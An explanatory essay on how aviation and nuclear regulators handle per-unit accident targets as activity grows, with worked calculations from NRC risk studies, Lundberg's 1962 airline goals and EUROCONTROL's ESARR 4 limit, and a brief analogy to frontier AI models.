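# Tightening per-unit safety targets as activity grows: aviation, nuclear power and frontier AI

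## What is a per-unit safety target, and what does growth do to it?

A safety target is a limit that a regulator or an industry sets on how often accidents may happen, usually per unit of activity, such as an hour of flight or a year of running one nuclear reactor. European air traffic management (ATM), which keeps aircraft apart and organises their flow, has a ceiling of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour on accidents to which it directly contributes, according to *Quantitative Safety Levels*, an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary. Nuclear regulators use comparable figures per reactor per year of operation.

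Per-unit targets are convenient because a designer can check one reactor against the number without knowing how many others exist. But if the number of reactors doubles and the target stays the same, the target allows twice as many accidents. Civil aviation and nuclear power have both had to decide what to do about this. Developers and regulators of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability) face a version of the same decision, since a cap on the risk from each model doesn't limit how many models there are or how widely people use them.

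### Units and frequencies

Aviation counts its activity in flights or in flight hours. A twelve-hour ocean crossing is one flight but twelve flight hours, so an airline that moves to longer routes can show a falling accident rate per hour with no change per flight. The nuclear unit is the reactor-year, one reactor operating for one year, and a large reactor and a small one count the same. By the end of 2021 the world's reactors had accumulated more than 19,000 reactor-years, by the count in Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*

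The rates are small, so engineers write them as powers of ten. A rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year is one event in 10,000 reactor-years, and 10⁻⁵ is one in 100,000. The European ATM figure is one accident in about 65 million flight hours.

Such a rate is a frequency. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines frequency as the average number of occurrences per unit of time. The occurrences need not be evenly spaced. If a plant loses its outside power supply with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻² a year, the average gap between losses is 20 years, but two could come in one winter. At 10⁻⁴ a year the average gap is 10,000 years, far longer than any plant will run. An analyst can still use that figure to calculate the chance of an accident over a realistic period, or combine it with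 the figures for other plants.

### Where a core damage frequency comes from

The most relevant nuclear rate here is the core damage frequency (CDF), the calculated chance per reactor-year of severe damage to the fuel in a reactor's core. Core damage means that radioactive material from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped, though often most of it does not. Siu and colleagues collect estimates that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 released about 0.55 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 about 1.2 million terabecquerels, yet each counts as one core damage accident. A separate measure, the large release frequency, covers large escapes of radioactive material.

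Core damage is too rare for engineers to estimate its frequency from a plant's own history, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts and people, using a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps. Analysts list initiating events, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches at every safety system according to whether that system works. To find the chance that a system fails, they draw a fault tree, which shows which combinations of failures in its pumps, valves and other parts would disable it. They also estimate how likely the operators are to make mistakes, given their training and procedures.

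The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* gives an example in which a reactor loses its normal supply of water and five other systems might replace it. Their chances of failing are 0.95, 0.26, 0.12, 0.32 and 0.28. Core damage follows only if all five fail, which has a probability of about 0.003, the product of the five numbers. If the initial loss of water happens once in 100 years on average (a figure chosen only for illustration), this path to core damage has a frequency of 0.01 × 0.003, or 3 in 100,000 per reactor-year. A full assessment contains thousands or more such paths, and the NRC adds up the frequencies of all those that end in core damage to get the plant's CDF.

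Multiplying the chances is valid only if each one accounts for the failures before it. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several safeguards together, as when a flood disables several pumps. An analyst who treated the pumps as independent would get a figure that was much too low. CDF estimates are also uncertain for other reasons. In the older full-scope studies that Siu and colleagues review, the high end of the range for a plant's CDF was typically at least about ten times the low end, and those ranges mostly left out errors in the models.

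The first comprehensive assessment of this kind was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, it calculated a 1 in 200 chance per year of a core melt somewhere in the country.

### Rate times activity

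That multiplication is the basic relation between a per-unit target and growth. Let N be the activity in a year (here, the number of reactors in operation) and r the accident rate per unit. Then:

expected accidents per year = N × r

If a country wants no more than A accidents a year on average, the rate must satisfy:

r ≤ A / N

When N doubles, the permitted rate, A/N, halves. This rate is an average over all the units, so if old reactors exceed it, new ones must stay below it to compensate.

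The chance of at least one accident in t years is:

1 − exp(−Nrt)

Here exp(−Nrt) is the chance that the whole period passes without an accident. While Nrt is below about 0.1, the chance of an accident is nearly equal to Nrt itself. The formula assumes a Poisson process, and Siu and colleagues list its conditions: the accident rate is constant, an accident in one period does not change the odds in another, and no two accidents happen at exactly the same moment. Real fleets break all of these conditions to some degree. In 2011 one tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi, and regulators changed their requirements afterwards. The formula is still good enough to show how the numbers scale.

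This example starts with 400 reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, and increases the number to 1,000. The starting figure is close to the present number, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 413 operable reactors at the end of 2025, according to Hunt (2026) in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*. In the IAEA's high case, small modular reactors (SMRs, units of up to 300 megawatts) provide 284 gigawatts by 2060, which would take 946 units of 300 megawatts or 1,136 of 250. Large reactors would add to that total, so 1,000 is if anything low for that scenario.

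| Reactors | Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents per year | Average gap between accidents | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 25 years | 70% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 years | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.04 | 25 years | 70% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 100 years | 26% |

If the rate per reactor stays the same, growth increases the frequency of accidents worldwide from one every 25 years on average to one every 10. To keep the original total, the average reactor has to be two and a half times safer, at 1 in 25,000. A rate of 1 in 100,000, a common target for new reactors, would more than offset the growth, but the chance of an accident within 30 years would still be about one in four.

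The starting rate of 1 in 10,000 is pessimistic for American plants. It is at the top of the range of recent calculated figures that Siu and colleagues found, which averaged about 1 in 20,000. For the whole US fleet, they calculated a rate of roughly 1 in 200 a year, or a 5% chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the country over ten years. The 1975 figure was also 1 in 200, but they call the match largely coincidental because the older study gave no figures for earthquakes or for fires inside the plant.

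A fixed per-unit safety target does not require reactors to become safer as their number grows, though they may do so anyway. In 1975, the NRC considered the prospect of 1,000 reactors operating in 2000 and said it was invalid to simply multiply the current accident rate by the future number of reactors. It reasoned that later reactors would differ from those of the day, and that cars and aircraft had had fewer accidents per unit as their numbers grew. This is a fair point about forecasting, and the total risk may stay level if reactors do improve.

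In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg applied the 1975 rate of 1 in 20,000 to a world with 10,000 breeder reactors (reactors that produce more fuel than they burn) and got one meltdown every two years. He thought that rate was acceptable to a company running a single reactor but too high for the system as a whole, because a meltdown anywhere would discredit breeders everywhere, much as trouble with a few DC-10 airliners grounded all of them. He expected the technology to improve, and mentioned a required rate of one in a million for breeders, which would mean one meltdown in a century among his 10,000 reactors. In *The future of nuclear energy* (1981), Weinberg still made any major commitment to nuclear power depend on a further cut in the probability of a plant-disabling accident.

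### One person's risk and a country's risk

Weinberg's single operator and his world system correspond to two ways of measuring risk. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person comes to harm in a year. Societal risk is the chance or expected number of accidents or deaths across a population or industry. The NRC used cars to explain the difference in 1975. An American had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in a car accident each year, which might affect how someone drives. For decisions about highway safety, the relevant figure was the national toll of about 55,000 deaths a year.

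Growth in the number of units can raise societal risk without raising individual risk. Someone who lives beside a nuclear plant faces no more risk when a utility builds another one 1,000 kilometres away, but the country can expect more accidents. A second reactor on the same site would raise the neighbour's risk, because the neighbour is exposed to both. Similarly, if air traffic doubles and the crash rate per flight stays the same, a passenger who takes ten flights a year faces the same risk as before, but the expected number of crashes doubles.

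A regulator that thinks mainly about individuals therefore has little reason to tighten a per-unit target as an industry grows. The NRC's safety goals, as Siu and colleagues summarise them, mention both kinds of risk. But the two numerical objectives behind the goals concern people who live near a plant, so neither limit changes when someone builds a distant reactor. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to these people's other risks of prompt accidental death, and plant operation should add no more than 0.1% to their other risks of fatal cancer.

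### Targets, limits and records

"One in 10,000 per reactor-year" can be a design target, a legal limit or a measured rate, and people discussing safety often switch between these meanings without saying so. A design target is a figure that engineers aim for and check by calculation, usually before the unit operates. A legal limit binds the operator, who can lose the right to operate by exceeding it. A measured rate is the number of past accidents divided by the amount of past activity.

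In American nuclear law, a numerical goal for core damage frequency (CDF) is a target rather than a limit, and exceeding it is not in itself a breach. The legal standard is "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC judges from a plant's design, construction, maintenance and compliance with the rules, with calculated risk as one consideration among several. In aviation, the regulator sets a target level of safety (TLS), a numerical accident rate that a system must not exceed. Each service provider must then show with argument and evidence that it meets the objectives set for it, as described in SKYbrary's *Acceptable Level of Safety*. Aviation figures can also be checked afterwards against recorded events, including minor incidents, which are far more common than accidents.

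Nuclear power has far fewer accidents to count. Visualizing Energy finds ten core-melt events up to 2021, counting Fukushima as one, or one per 1,900 reactor-years, and warns that the present risk is significantly lower. Other estimates from the world record run from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, depending on which reactors and accidents they include and whether they count Fukushima once or three times. Nearly all of that range lies above the calculated figures for American plants. Siu and colleagues reject the world averages as a basis for regulation because the averages treat every plant as identical and unchanged over the decades, but they accept that a large gap between the averages and the calculated figures should prompt analysts to re-examine their models. The record cannot show in any useful time whether reactors meet the strictest targets, because 400 reactors with a rate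 of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year would average one accident every 250 years.

### Three responses to growth

A regulator can keep the per-unit rate the same as its industry grows. Each person near a plant then has the same protection as before, but the expected number of accidents rises in proportion to activity, from 0.04 to 0.1 a year in the example above.

It can instead aim to keep the yearly number of accidents from rising above A as activity grows. This is called the no-increase objective, and it requires cutting the average accident rate to A/N, where N is the yearly amount of activity, and cutting it again whenever N rises.

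Or it can balance cost against harm, tightening the rate as long as the harm prevented by the next step is worth more than the step costs. The NRC already does something similar when it considers new requirements for existing plants. It puts a money value on the expected benefits, such as lower radiation doses from accidents, and compares them with the cost. Growth strengthens the case for some measures more than others. Working out a better design costs the same for 1,000 reactors as for 400, but the benefit is larger. An extra pump has to go into every reactor, so its total cost rises along with its total benefit. The best rate may well fall as the industry grows, but not necessarily in proportion to 1/N.

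## Where did aviation get the aim that accidents should not rise with traffic?

In 1962 Bo Lundberg, head of Sweden's Aeronautical Research Institute, argued in his lecture *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation* that the airlines' accident rate had to fall steeply because their traffic was going to grow steeply. He accepted that flying was already safe for any one traveller. About 11 passengers died per billion passenger-miles (a passenger-mile is one passenger carried one mile). He estimated that someone could fly nonstop for about 50 years before reaching an even chance of being killed, and he thought travellers could forget about the risk.

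He worried about the total number of deaths, because the rate had stopped improving in about 1953 while traffic was growing by about 12% a year. He projected that if the rate stayed flat, scheduled flights would kill around 30,000 people a year by the early 2000s. Charter flights, which had a worse record, would bring the annual toll to some 60,000 by about 2010, with three or four crashes making headlines every day.

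Lundberg believed public confidence depended on the absolute number of accidents and deaths, because people judge flying by how often they read or hear about a crash. He also believed fear was already holding the industry back, at a time when about 97% of the world's people had never flown. His evidence for this was thin. He quoted two aviation magazines and mentioned investigations in which people often named fear as the main disadvantage of flying. But traffic had kept growing for a decade even though, with a flat rate, deaths must have risen too.

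### Lundberg's stepped goals

About 800 passengers a year were then dying on scheduled airlines, and Lundberg assumed the public would need to see fewer than half as many deaths. He therefore worked out how fast the death rate would have to fall to keep deaths at 400 a year. This is the A/N calculation from the previous section, with deaths in place of accidents. In the table below, rates are passenger deaths per billion passenger-miles, and the third column is 400 divided by his traffic projection.

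| Year | Projected traffic (billion passenger-miles) | Rate that keeps deaths at 400 | Lundberg's suggested goal | Deaths per year at that goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 450 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 450 |
| 1995 | 1,200 | 0.33 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 480 to 720 |
| 2010 | 2,500 | 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.4 | 625 to 1,000 |

Holding deaths at 400 until 2010 would have required a rate almost 70 times lower than in 1962. Lundberg, an early advocate of tying the rate to traffic, called this desirable in theory but unattainable in practice. He instead proposed goals that would let deaths rise moderately after 1980, and he left open whether that was acceptable.

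He wanted the goals to change in steps about 15 years apart because safety responds slowly to new regulations and designs. The 1962 safety record reflected regulations and designs from 10 to 15 years earlier, so a target that changed every year would have been meaningless. He suggested setting each later goal 20 to 25 years ahead, once people could see how safety and public confidence had developed.

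Lundberg doubted that the industry could reach these goals by investigating each crash and fixing its cause, because too many accidents came from combinations of failures that nobody had foreseen. Checking a new aircraft through flight experience was also slow, since confirming a rate of one fatal accident in 300,000 hours would take about 1.5 million hours of flying, or roughly 50 years with ten test aircraft. He proposed dividing the maximum total risk into shares, one for each group of accident causes, so that engineers could keep within each share before the aircraft entered service.

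Lundberg also held that the limit for a type of aircraft should not depend on how many of them were flying. Some people in the industry thought a rare type could be allowed a higher accident rate, since a small fleet would have few accidents anyway. Lundberg replied that total accidents would then rise with the number of types, that a regulator could not know in advance how large a fleet would become, and that it would be unjust to punish a successful design with a stricter limit. Under his scheme, the goal tightens for everyone as the whole industry grows, and no fleet or airline faces a stricter goal than the others because of its own growth.

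The same reasoning reached general readers through *Safety in the Air*, a *Time* essay from later in the 1960s. It describes a loop in which safer aircraft make people less afraid, so more people fly, and casualties rise unless the chance of an accident falls further. The essay quotes Jeremiah Dempsey, the general manager of Aer Lingus, as saying that nothing hampers civil aviation more than fear. Boeing was about to start building the 500-passenger 747, so a single crash could soon kill far more people than before.

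### The collision target and its revision

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, set numerical targets for a narrower danger, collisions between aircraft en route. Its target level of safety was 2 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour per dimension. For systems introduced after 2000, ICAO cut this to 5 × 10⁻⁹, a quarter of the earlier figure.

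The dimensions are height, sideways distance and distance along the route. When two aircraft fly towards each other on the same route at different heights, only the height difference keeps them apart. If one strays to the other's level and they collide, the accident counts against the vertical allowance. Each dimension has its own allowance, so the limit for all en-route collisions is three times the published figure, or 6 × 10⁻⁸ under the old target and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ under the new one. The division resembles Lundberg's shares but is much coarser.

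Brooker (2002), in *Airborne Separation Assurance Systems*, assumed a round figure of one million en-route flight hours a year over the United Kingdom. At that level of traffic, the new target of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour would allow one mid-air collision in about 134 years, counting each collision as two fatal accidents, one for each aircraft. The old target would have allowed one in about 33 years. Traffic could therefore grow fourfold under the new target before the expected number of collisions exceeded what the old target allowed at the original traffic level.

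The revision allowed for growth, but according to Brooker, analysts usually set such targets by extending the historical trend in accident rates, not by starting from a traffic forecast. Because those rates have fallen over time, each new target is tighter than the last. This keeps the yearly number of collisions level only if the rate happens to fall as fast as traffic rises. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, later made the link to traffic explicit with its no-increase objective.

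Counting accidents is too slow a way to check this target, as it is for the strictest reactor targets. Brooker considers a period of 133 million flight hours, in which an airspace that exactly met the target would average one accident. If no accidents happened in that time, an analyst could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was less than three times the target. Regulators therefore use models built from measured height errors, traffic patterns and reported incidents.

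These models can show that a planned change would miss its safety target. In 2005 the African and Indian Ocean region was preparing to halve the vertical spacing between cruising aircraft to 1,000 feet, which would nearly double the number of usable flight levels. Moek and Smeltink (2005) estimated the resulting collision risk in *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean*, written for the body that monitored the region's airspace. The risk from aircraft failing to hold their height accurately met its limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, but the total vertical risk, which included mistakes by pilots and controllers, exceeded its limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹. The true risk was probably higher, because crews and controllers had most likely not reported all their incidents. Moek and Smeltink called for significant measures to bring the total risk below the limit.

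### The American goal of 1997

In 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people, and TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing 230. After the TWA crash, President Clinton appointed a commission led by Vice President Al Gore. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña had declared a goal of zero accidents, but the commission chose a goal it considered more realistic.

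The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) recommended cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years. The rate had fallen sharply between 1950 and 1970 and then stayed low but flat for two decades, much as Lundberg had feared, so more traffic would bring more accidents. The commission cited a Boeing projection that, if the rate did not change, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. Experts at NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, were confident that a fivefold cut was possible with the right resources.

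Congress's own commission, led by former congressman Norman Mineta, endorsed the same goal in December 1997. Its safety report, reprinted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Safe Flight into the Next Millennium* (1998), projected that accidents destroying a large American jet would rise from three or four a year to six or seven by 2010. The US Government Accountability Office later made a similar estimate for a broader group of flights that included small commuter aircraft. Its *Aviation Safety* (2000) started from an average of six fatal commercial accidents a year in 1994–96 and found that traffic growth could raise this to nine a year by 2007 if the accident rate stayed the same.

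The 80% goal went well beyond preventing a rise in accidents. By GAO's figures, cutting the accident rate by one third would have kept the total at six instead of the projected nine. An 80% cut would have reduced it to about two.

### How the safety teams chose what to fix

In April 1998 the FAA launched a joint programme with industry called Safer Skies. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brought together airlines, aircraft builders, pilots' unions and government, took on the commercial side. Experts sorted past accidents by type to find the most serious threats, traced the root causes, and looked for "interventions", actions that would break the chain of events leading to a crash. The plan was to put resources into the best interventions first.

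The Mineta commission had proposed criteria for ranking safety measures: how many accidents or incidents a measure would address, how severe these were, how well the measure was likely to work, and whether it might have unintended effects. It thought a few well-supported actions would save more lives than small efforts on each of the hundreds of recommendations then in circulation.

GAO counted 85 fatal commercial accidents in 1988–97, of which 58 fell into three groups: pilots losing control, pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground or water, and crashes on approach and landing. The programme also addressed weather, engines that threw out broken parts, and intrusions onto runways. These had caused only nine fatal accidents, but the planners thought they could cause many more. Together the six problems accounted for about 79% of the 85 accidents.

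Fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any particular measure was working. GAO found in 2000 that only one of the five teams already carrying out measures had developed another way to check whether they worked. Airlines increasingly looked for warning signs in flights that had ended safely. US Airways, for example, analysed flight recorder data from hundreds of flights and found that many of its aircraft were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2007). The FAA then changed the approach procedure, and the airport installed a system to guide aircraft down at the proper angle.

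### Did the United States reach the goal?

When the ten years ended in September 2007, the fatal accident rate had fallen by about 65%, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. That was short of the 80% goal but more than enough to offset the traffic growth GAO had projected.

The size of the fall depends heavily on how one measures it. The newspaper gives a rate of one fatal accident in about 4.5 million departures, compared with one in nearly 2 million in 1997. Those rounded rates imply a fall nearer 56%. The Gore commission started from a lower rate of 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, or one in about 3.3 million. From that rate, one in 4.5 million would be a fall of only about a quarter. The two sources must have counted different sets of flights or accidents.

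Safer Skies also stated its goal per flight hour, while the 2007 result is per departure and averaged over three years. In 2000 GAO warned that the programme, the FAA and the Department of Transportation had not agreed on how to measure progress. The FAA has since reported a larger fall, of 83% between 1998 and 2008, but in fatality risk, which reflects how many people die as well as how many accidents happen.

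An example from 2007 shows the difference between counting accidents and counting deaths. The only fatal airliner accident in the United States that year, up to early October, killed a mechanic who fell to the pavement while trying to close the door of a chartered Boeing 737. A count of fatal accidents treats his death the same as the crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed 230 people. The goal used a three-year average because only about two accidents were expected a year, so one more or one fewer by chance would change the annual rate by half.

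### Deaths or headlines?

These sources combine a moral motive for the aim with a commercial one. Each death is a loss, so a growing industry should not kill more people each year. Frequent crashes may also frighten customers away, even if each flight is as safe as before.

Lundberg made both an ethical and a commercial argument. He quoted with approval a magazine writer who objected to treating a dead passenger as a statistic, and his abstract ends with a call for ethical rules to guide technological progress. But his main argument was commercial. He measured aviation's progress by the number of people it carried, and he presented safety as the most efficient way to promote the industry. *Avoiding Aviation Gridlock and Reducing the Accident Rate* (1997), the full report of the National Civil Aviation Review Commission (the Mineta commission), likewise warned that public confidence would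 slowly erode over 10 to 15 years without significant improvements.

The two motives can lead to different targets. Lundberg made one exception to his uniform limit. He asked for a stricter limit for very large aircraft, because a crash that kills several hundred people damages confidence more than smaller accidents do. A simple count of deaths doesn't support this exception. If two aircraft types have the same chance of crashing per flight, moving passengers from small aircraft to large ones produces fewer but deadlier crashes, and the expected number of deaths stays the same.

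The American goals also fit the commercial motive better. By GAO's count, general aviation, which includes private flying and corporate jets, accounted for 82% of American aviation deaths in 1988–97, and commercial flights for 18%. Yet the 80% goal applied only to commercial flights. For general aviation, the programme set a ceiling of 350 fatal accidents in 2007, about 20% below the number it expected with growth. Its interim ceiling of 379 a year was higher than the 354 in 1999. If the programme had been concerned only with total deaths, it would have put more effort into private flying. But there is a moral case for treating ticket-holders differently, since they pay someone else to carry them safely, while a private pilot has some control over the risk. Lundberg drew the same distinction between airline passengers and people driving their own cars.

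The commercial motive also depends on a prediction that the public will lose confidence in flying as crashes increase. Lundberg conceded that people might become somewhat hardened to aviation's death toll, but he did not expect this to prevent the loss of confidence. If people did get used to more crashes, that would weaken the commercial case for holding the total down but not the moral one.

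## How did European air traffic management turn that aim into a number?

In the late 1990s EUROCONTROL wrote the no-increase objective into its plans for air traffic management (ATM). A board it created in December 1997 drafted the ATM Strategy for 2000+, which was due to go to Europe's transport ministers in spring 1999 (Flight Safety Foundation, 1998). Under the strategy, the yearly number of ATM-induced accidents must not increase, however much traffic grows.

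EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission converted this yearly total into a per-unit target. Its *SRC DOC 1-Safety Minima Study* (2000) collected the targets already in use in aviation. Its *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (April 2001), better known as ESARR 4, then limited ATM's direct contribution to at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. The two figures agree if an average flight lasts about an hour and a half.

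### What the limit covers

ESARR 4 uses ICAO's definition of an accident, which includes deaths, serious injuries and structural damage that would normally need major repair. ATM contributes directly to an accident if an ATM event was in the chain of causes and the accident would not have happened without it. A collision between two aircraft that a controller had cleared to the same height would count, but a crash after an engine failure normally would not. The limit applies to commercial aircraft heavier than 2.25 tonnes, excluding helicopters.

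The number of deaths makes no difference under ESARR 4. EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements* (2005) explains that the toll depends on things ATM does not control, such as the size of the aircraft and whether rescue services are available. ESARR 4 therefore has no equivalent of Lundberg's stricter limit for very large aircraft.

Air traffic service providers apply the limit when they change their equipment, procedures or staff tasks. For each change, they list the hazards and grade each hazard's worst credible effect on a five-step scale, from accidents (class 1) through serious, major and significant incidents to no effect on safety (class 5). They then have to show that each hazard will be rare enough for its class. In 2001 only class 1 had a numerical limit. EUROCONTROL did not have enough reliable incident data to set the others, so it left them to national regulators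 for the time being.

The limit covers the whole ATM system, so any single hazard may use only a share of it. If 20 hazards could each lead to an accident and shared the limit equally, each would get about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. EUROCONTROL warned that someone could "unscrupulously" divide the system into many smaller systems and let each one use the full limit. To prevent this, regulators have to check how each new part fits into the whole. But ESARR 4 prescribes no method for dividing the limit, because EUROCONTROL thought only the system's designers knew enough to do it.

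ESARR 4 also requires providers to improve safety beyond the target "whenever reasonable", so 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ is the worst performance a regulator may accept.

### The division by future traffic

EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) sets out the calculation behind the European figure so that individual countries can repeat it. The analyst takes the average number of accidents per year in 1988–1999 and multiplies it by the share to which ATM contributed directly, which EUROCONTROL put at 2%. The result is the yearly number of ATM accidents that must not rise. Dividing it by the flight hours expected in 2015 gives the limit:

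limit = (accidents per year × 0.02) / flight hours in 2015

This is the A/N calculation from the first section, with a traffic forecast in place of N. EUROCONTROL recorded the accident count and the forecast in a separate paper, SRC Policy Document 1, but their ratio can be estimated from the published limit. For every 10 million flights in 2015, the limit allows 0.23 accidents a year with a direct ATM contribution, or about one every four years. If those are 2% of all accidents, the baseline must have had about 12 accidents a year from all causes for every 10 million forecast flights.

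The 2% share affects the limit as much as the traffic forecast does. If experts had attributed 4% of accidents to ATM, the limit would have been twice as high. The share is partly a judgement. EUROCONTROL explains that experts decided the maximum acceptable ATM contribution, then used about 20 years of accident history to check that their figure was credible.

They did not want to rely on the records alone because the records were incomplete and inconsistent. If states fail to report ATM's part in accidents, ATM looks safer than it is, so a no-increase rule starts from too low a number and sets too strict a limit. Poor reporting normally has the opposite effect and makes a regulator too lenient.

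These inputs are too uncertain to justify the three digits in "1.55". A note in ESARR 4 itself describes the figure as an order of magnitude.

### A limit fixed for 2015

EUROCONTROL chose a single limit based on traffic in 2015 instead of recalculating it every year as traffic grew. It planned to test the assumptions periodically but avoid changing the limit too often, because frequent changes would give ATM designers a "moving target". Lundberg had proposed steps of about 15 years for similar reasons, and the period from 2001 to 2015 is close to that length.

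Because the limit is based on a fixed year, it is stricter than the objective at first and looser later. Suppose traffic grows by 3.6% a year, the middle forecast that EUROCONTROL was using in 2003. In 2004, when ESARR 4 was due to take effect, traffic would be 68% of its 2015 level. A system that exactly met the limit would have about a third fewer accidents than the baseline in 2004 and the same number in 2015. If growth continued at that pace and nobody revised the limit, it would allow 42% more accidents than the baseline by 2025.

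The early strictness makes sense for equipment that stays in service for many years, because a system that was just good enough for 2004 traffic would have needed replacing or improving almost at once. But the limit accounts for growth only up to 2015. After that, it is an ordinary fixed rate, and the number of accidents it permits rises with traffic again.

### The national version

A state that follows EUROCONTROL's method divides its own yearly number of ATM accidents by its own forecast for 2015 and compares the result with the European limit. If the national figure is higher, meaning less safe, the state must use the European limit, but if it is lower, the state may use either.

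For example, a state that had one accident of any kind every two years and used the 2% share would count 0.01 ATM accidents a year. If it expected 500,000 flight hours in 2015, its national figure would be 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. That is above the European limit of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸, so the European limit would apply.

Under these rules, a state with a better record could let its accidents increase. If its own figure were 1 × 10⁻⁸ and it adopted the European limit, it could have 55% more ATM accidents in 2015 than before and still comply. The European total would stay within the objective because no state may exceed the common rate. But some countries took the strategy to mean that the number of accidents must not rise in any individual country, in which case a state with a good record could not use the looser limit.

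The calculation fails for a state that has had no ATM accidents, because it gives a rate of zero, which no system can guarantee. EUROCONTROL says a state with no accident records can search ICAO's database and, if it finds nothing there, adopt the European limit. A state that has had accidents, but none involving ATM, can assume the European share of 2% or ask a group of experts to choose a share that suits local conditions. States without a traffic forecast can use EUROCONTROL's, which in 2003 ranged from 2.5% to 4.7% growth a year. EUROCONTROL suggested using the high figure unless a state had reasons to choose another.

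So a small state's limit is often a poor guide to its own safety record. In the example above, an airspace with 500,000 flight hours a year that exactly met the European limit would average one ATM accident in about 130 years. It would normally have none during EUROCONTROL's 12-year baseline, even if its true rate were several times higher. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that the first national figures would be very uncertain and advised states to review them regularly, but it did not make the method compulsory.

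### A worked example for navigation

Some projects affect several kinds of accident at once. A new landing aid, for instance, may prevent aircraft from hitting the ground short of the runway and may also change the risk of collision on the runway. EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft method not yet validated, calculates separate targets for six kinds of accident and for each phase of flight. It uses data on fatal accidents to large Western-built commercial jets worldwide in 1990–2002.

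The target for mid-air collisions shows how it works:

- Three of these jets were in fatal mid-air collisions during 207.4 million flights, a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight.
- Reported near misses in the United Kingdom had been falling by about 4.5% a year per flight hour. The analysts assumed that collisions had become rarer at the same pace, and multiplied the rate by 0.69 to bring it up to 2004. This gave 1.0 × 10⁻⁸.
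- To allow for traffic growth until 2015, they multiplied by 0.55, which gave 5.5 × 10⁻⁹.
- They estimated that ATM contributes directly to 72% of mid-air collisions, so its own share of the target was about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight.

The factor of 0.55 implements the no-increase objective. EUROCONTROL forecast traffic growth of between 2.4% and 5.3% a year for 2005–2011, with 3.7% the most likely. The analysts took the highest figure, extended it to 2015, and cut the target by 5.3% a year for 11 years, which gives 0.947¹¹ = 0.55.

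That is slightly stricter than the objective requires. Traffic that grows by 5.3% a year for 11 years reaches 1.053¹¹, or 1.76 times its original level, and dividing by 1.76 gives 0.57. Cutting a rate by 5.3% does a little more than cancel growth of 5.3%, just as a price that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up below where it started. The choice of forecast matters far more:

| Traffic growth per year | Traffic in 2015 (2004 = 1) | Factor from dividing by traffic | Factor from cutting the rate each year | Accidents in 2015 if the rate falls to 0.55 (2004 = 1) |
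|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 3.7% | 1.49 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 5.3% | 1.76 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

EUROCONTROL preferred the high forecast because a target based on it would keep the number of accidents level even if traffic grew quickly. If traffic grew at the most likely rate, accidents would fall by 18%. EUROCONTROL added that if the target proved too demanding, analysts could reconsider how likely the high forecast was.

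The required cut was also close to what aviation was already achieving. In the same data, the overall fatal accident rate fell by about 4.5% a year from 1990 to 2002. If that decline had continued, it would have slightly more than offset growth of 3.7% a year, but not growth of 5.3%.

### How well do the two calculations agree?

Adding up ATM's share of all six kinds of accident gives a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, 1.6 times the ESARR 4 figure. EUROCONTROL considered the agreement good, given how uncertain the inputs were.

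It is a weak check, though, because about half of the total comes from taxiway collisions, and large Western jets had no fatal ones in those 13 years. The analysts instead used a modelled estimate equivalent to 0.7 of an accident. They then multiplied it by 97 to include non-fatal accidents, since nearly all taxiway collisions damage aircraft without killing anyone, and assumed a direct ATM contribution of 10%. A different guess at any of these steps would have changed the total considerably.

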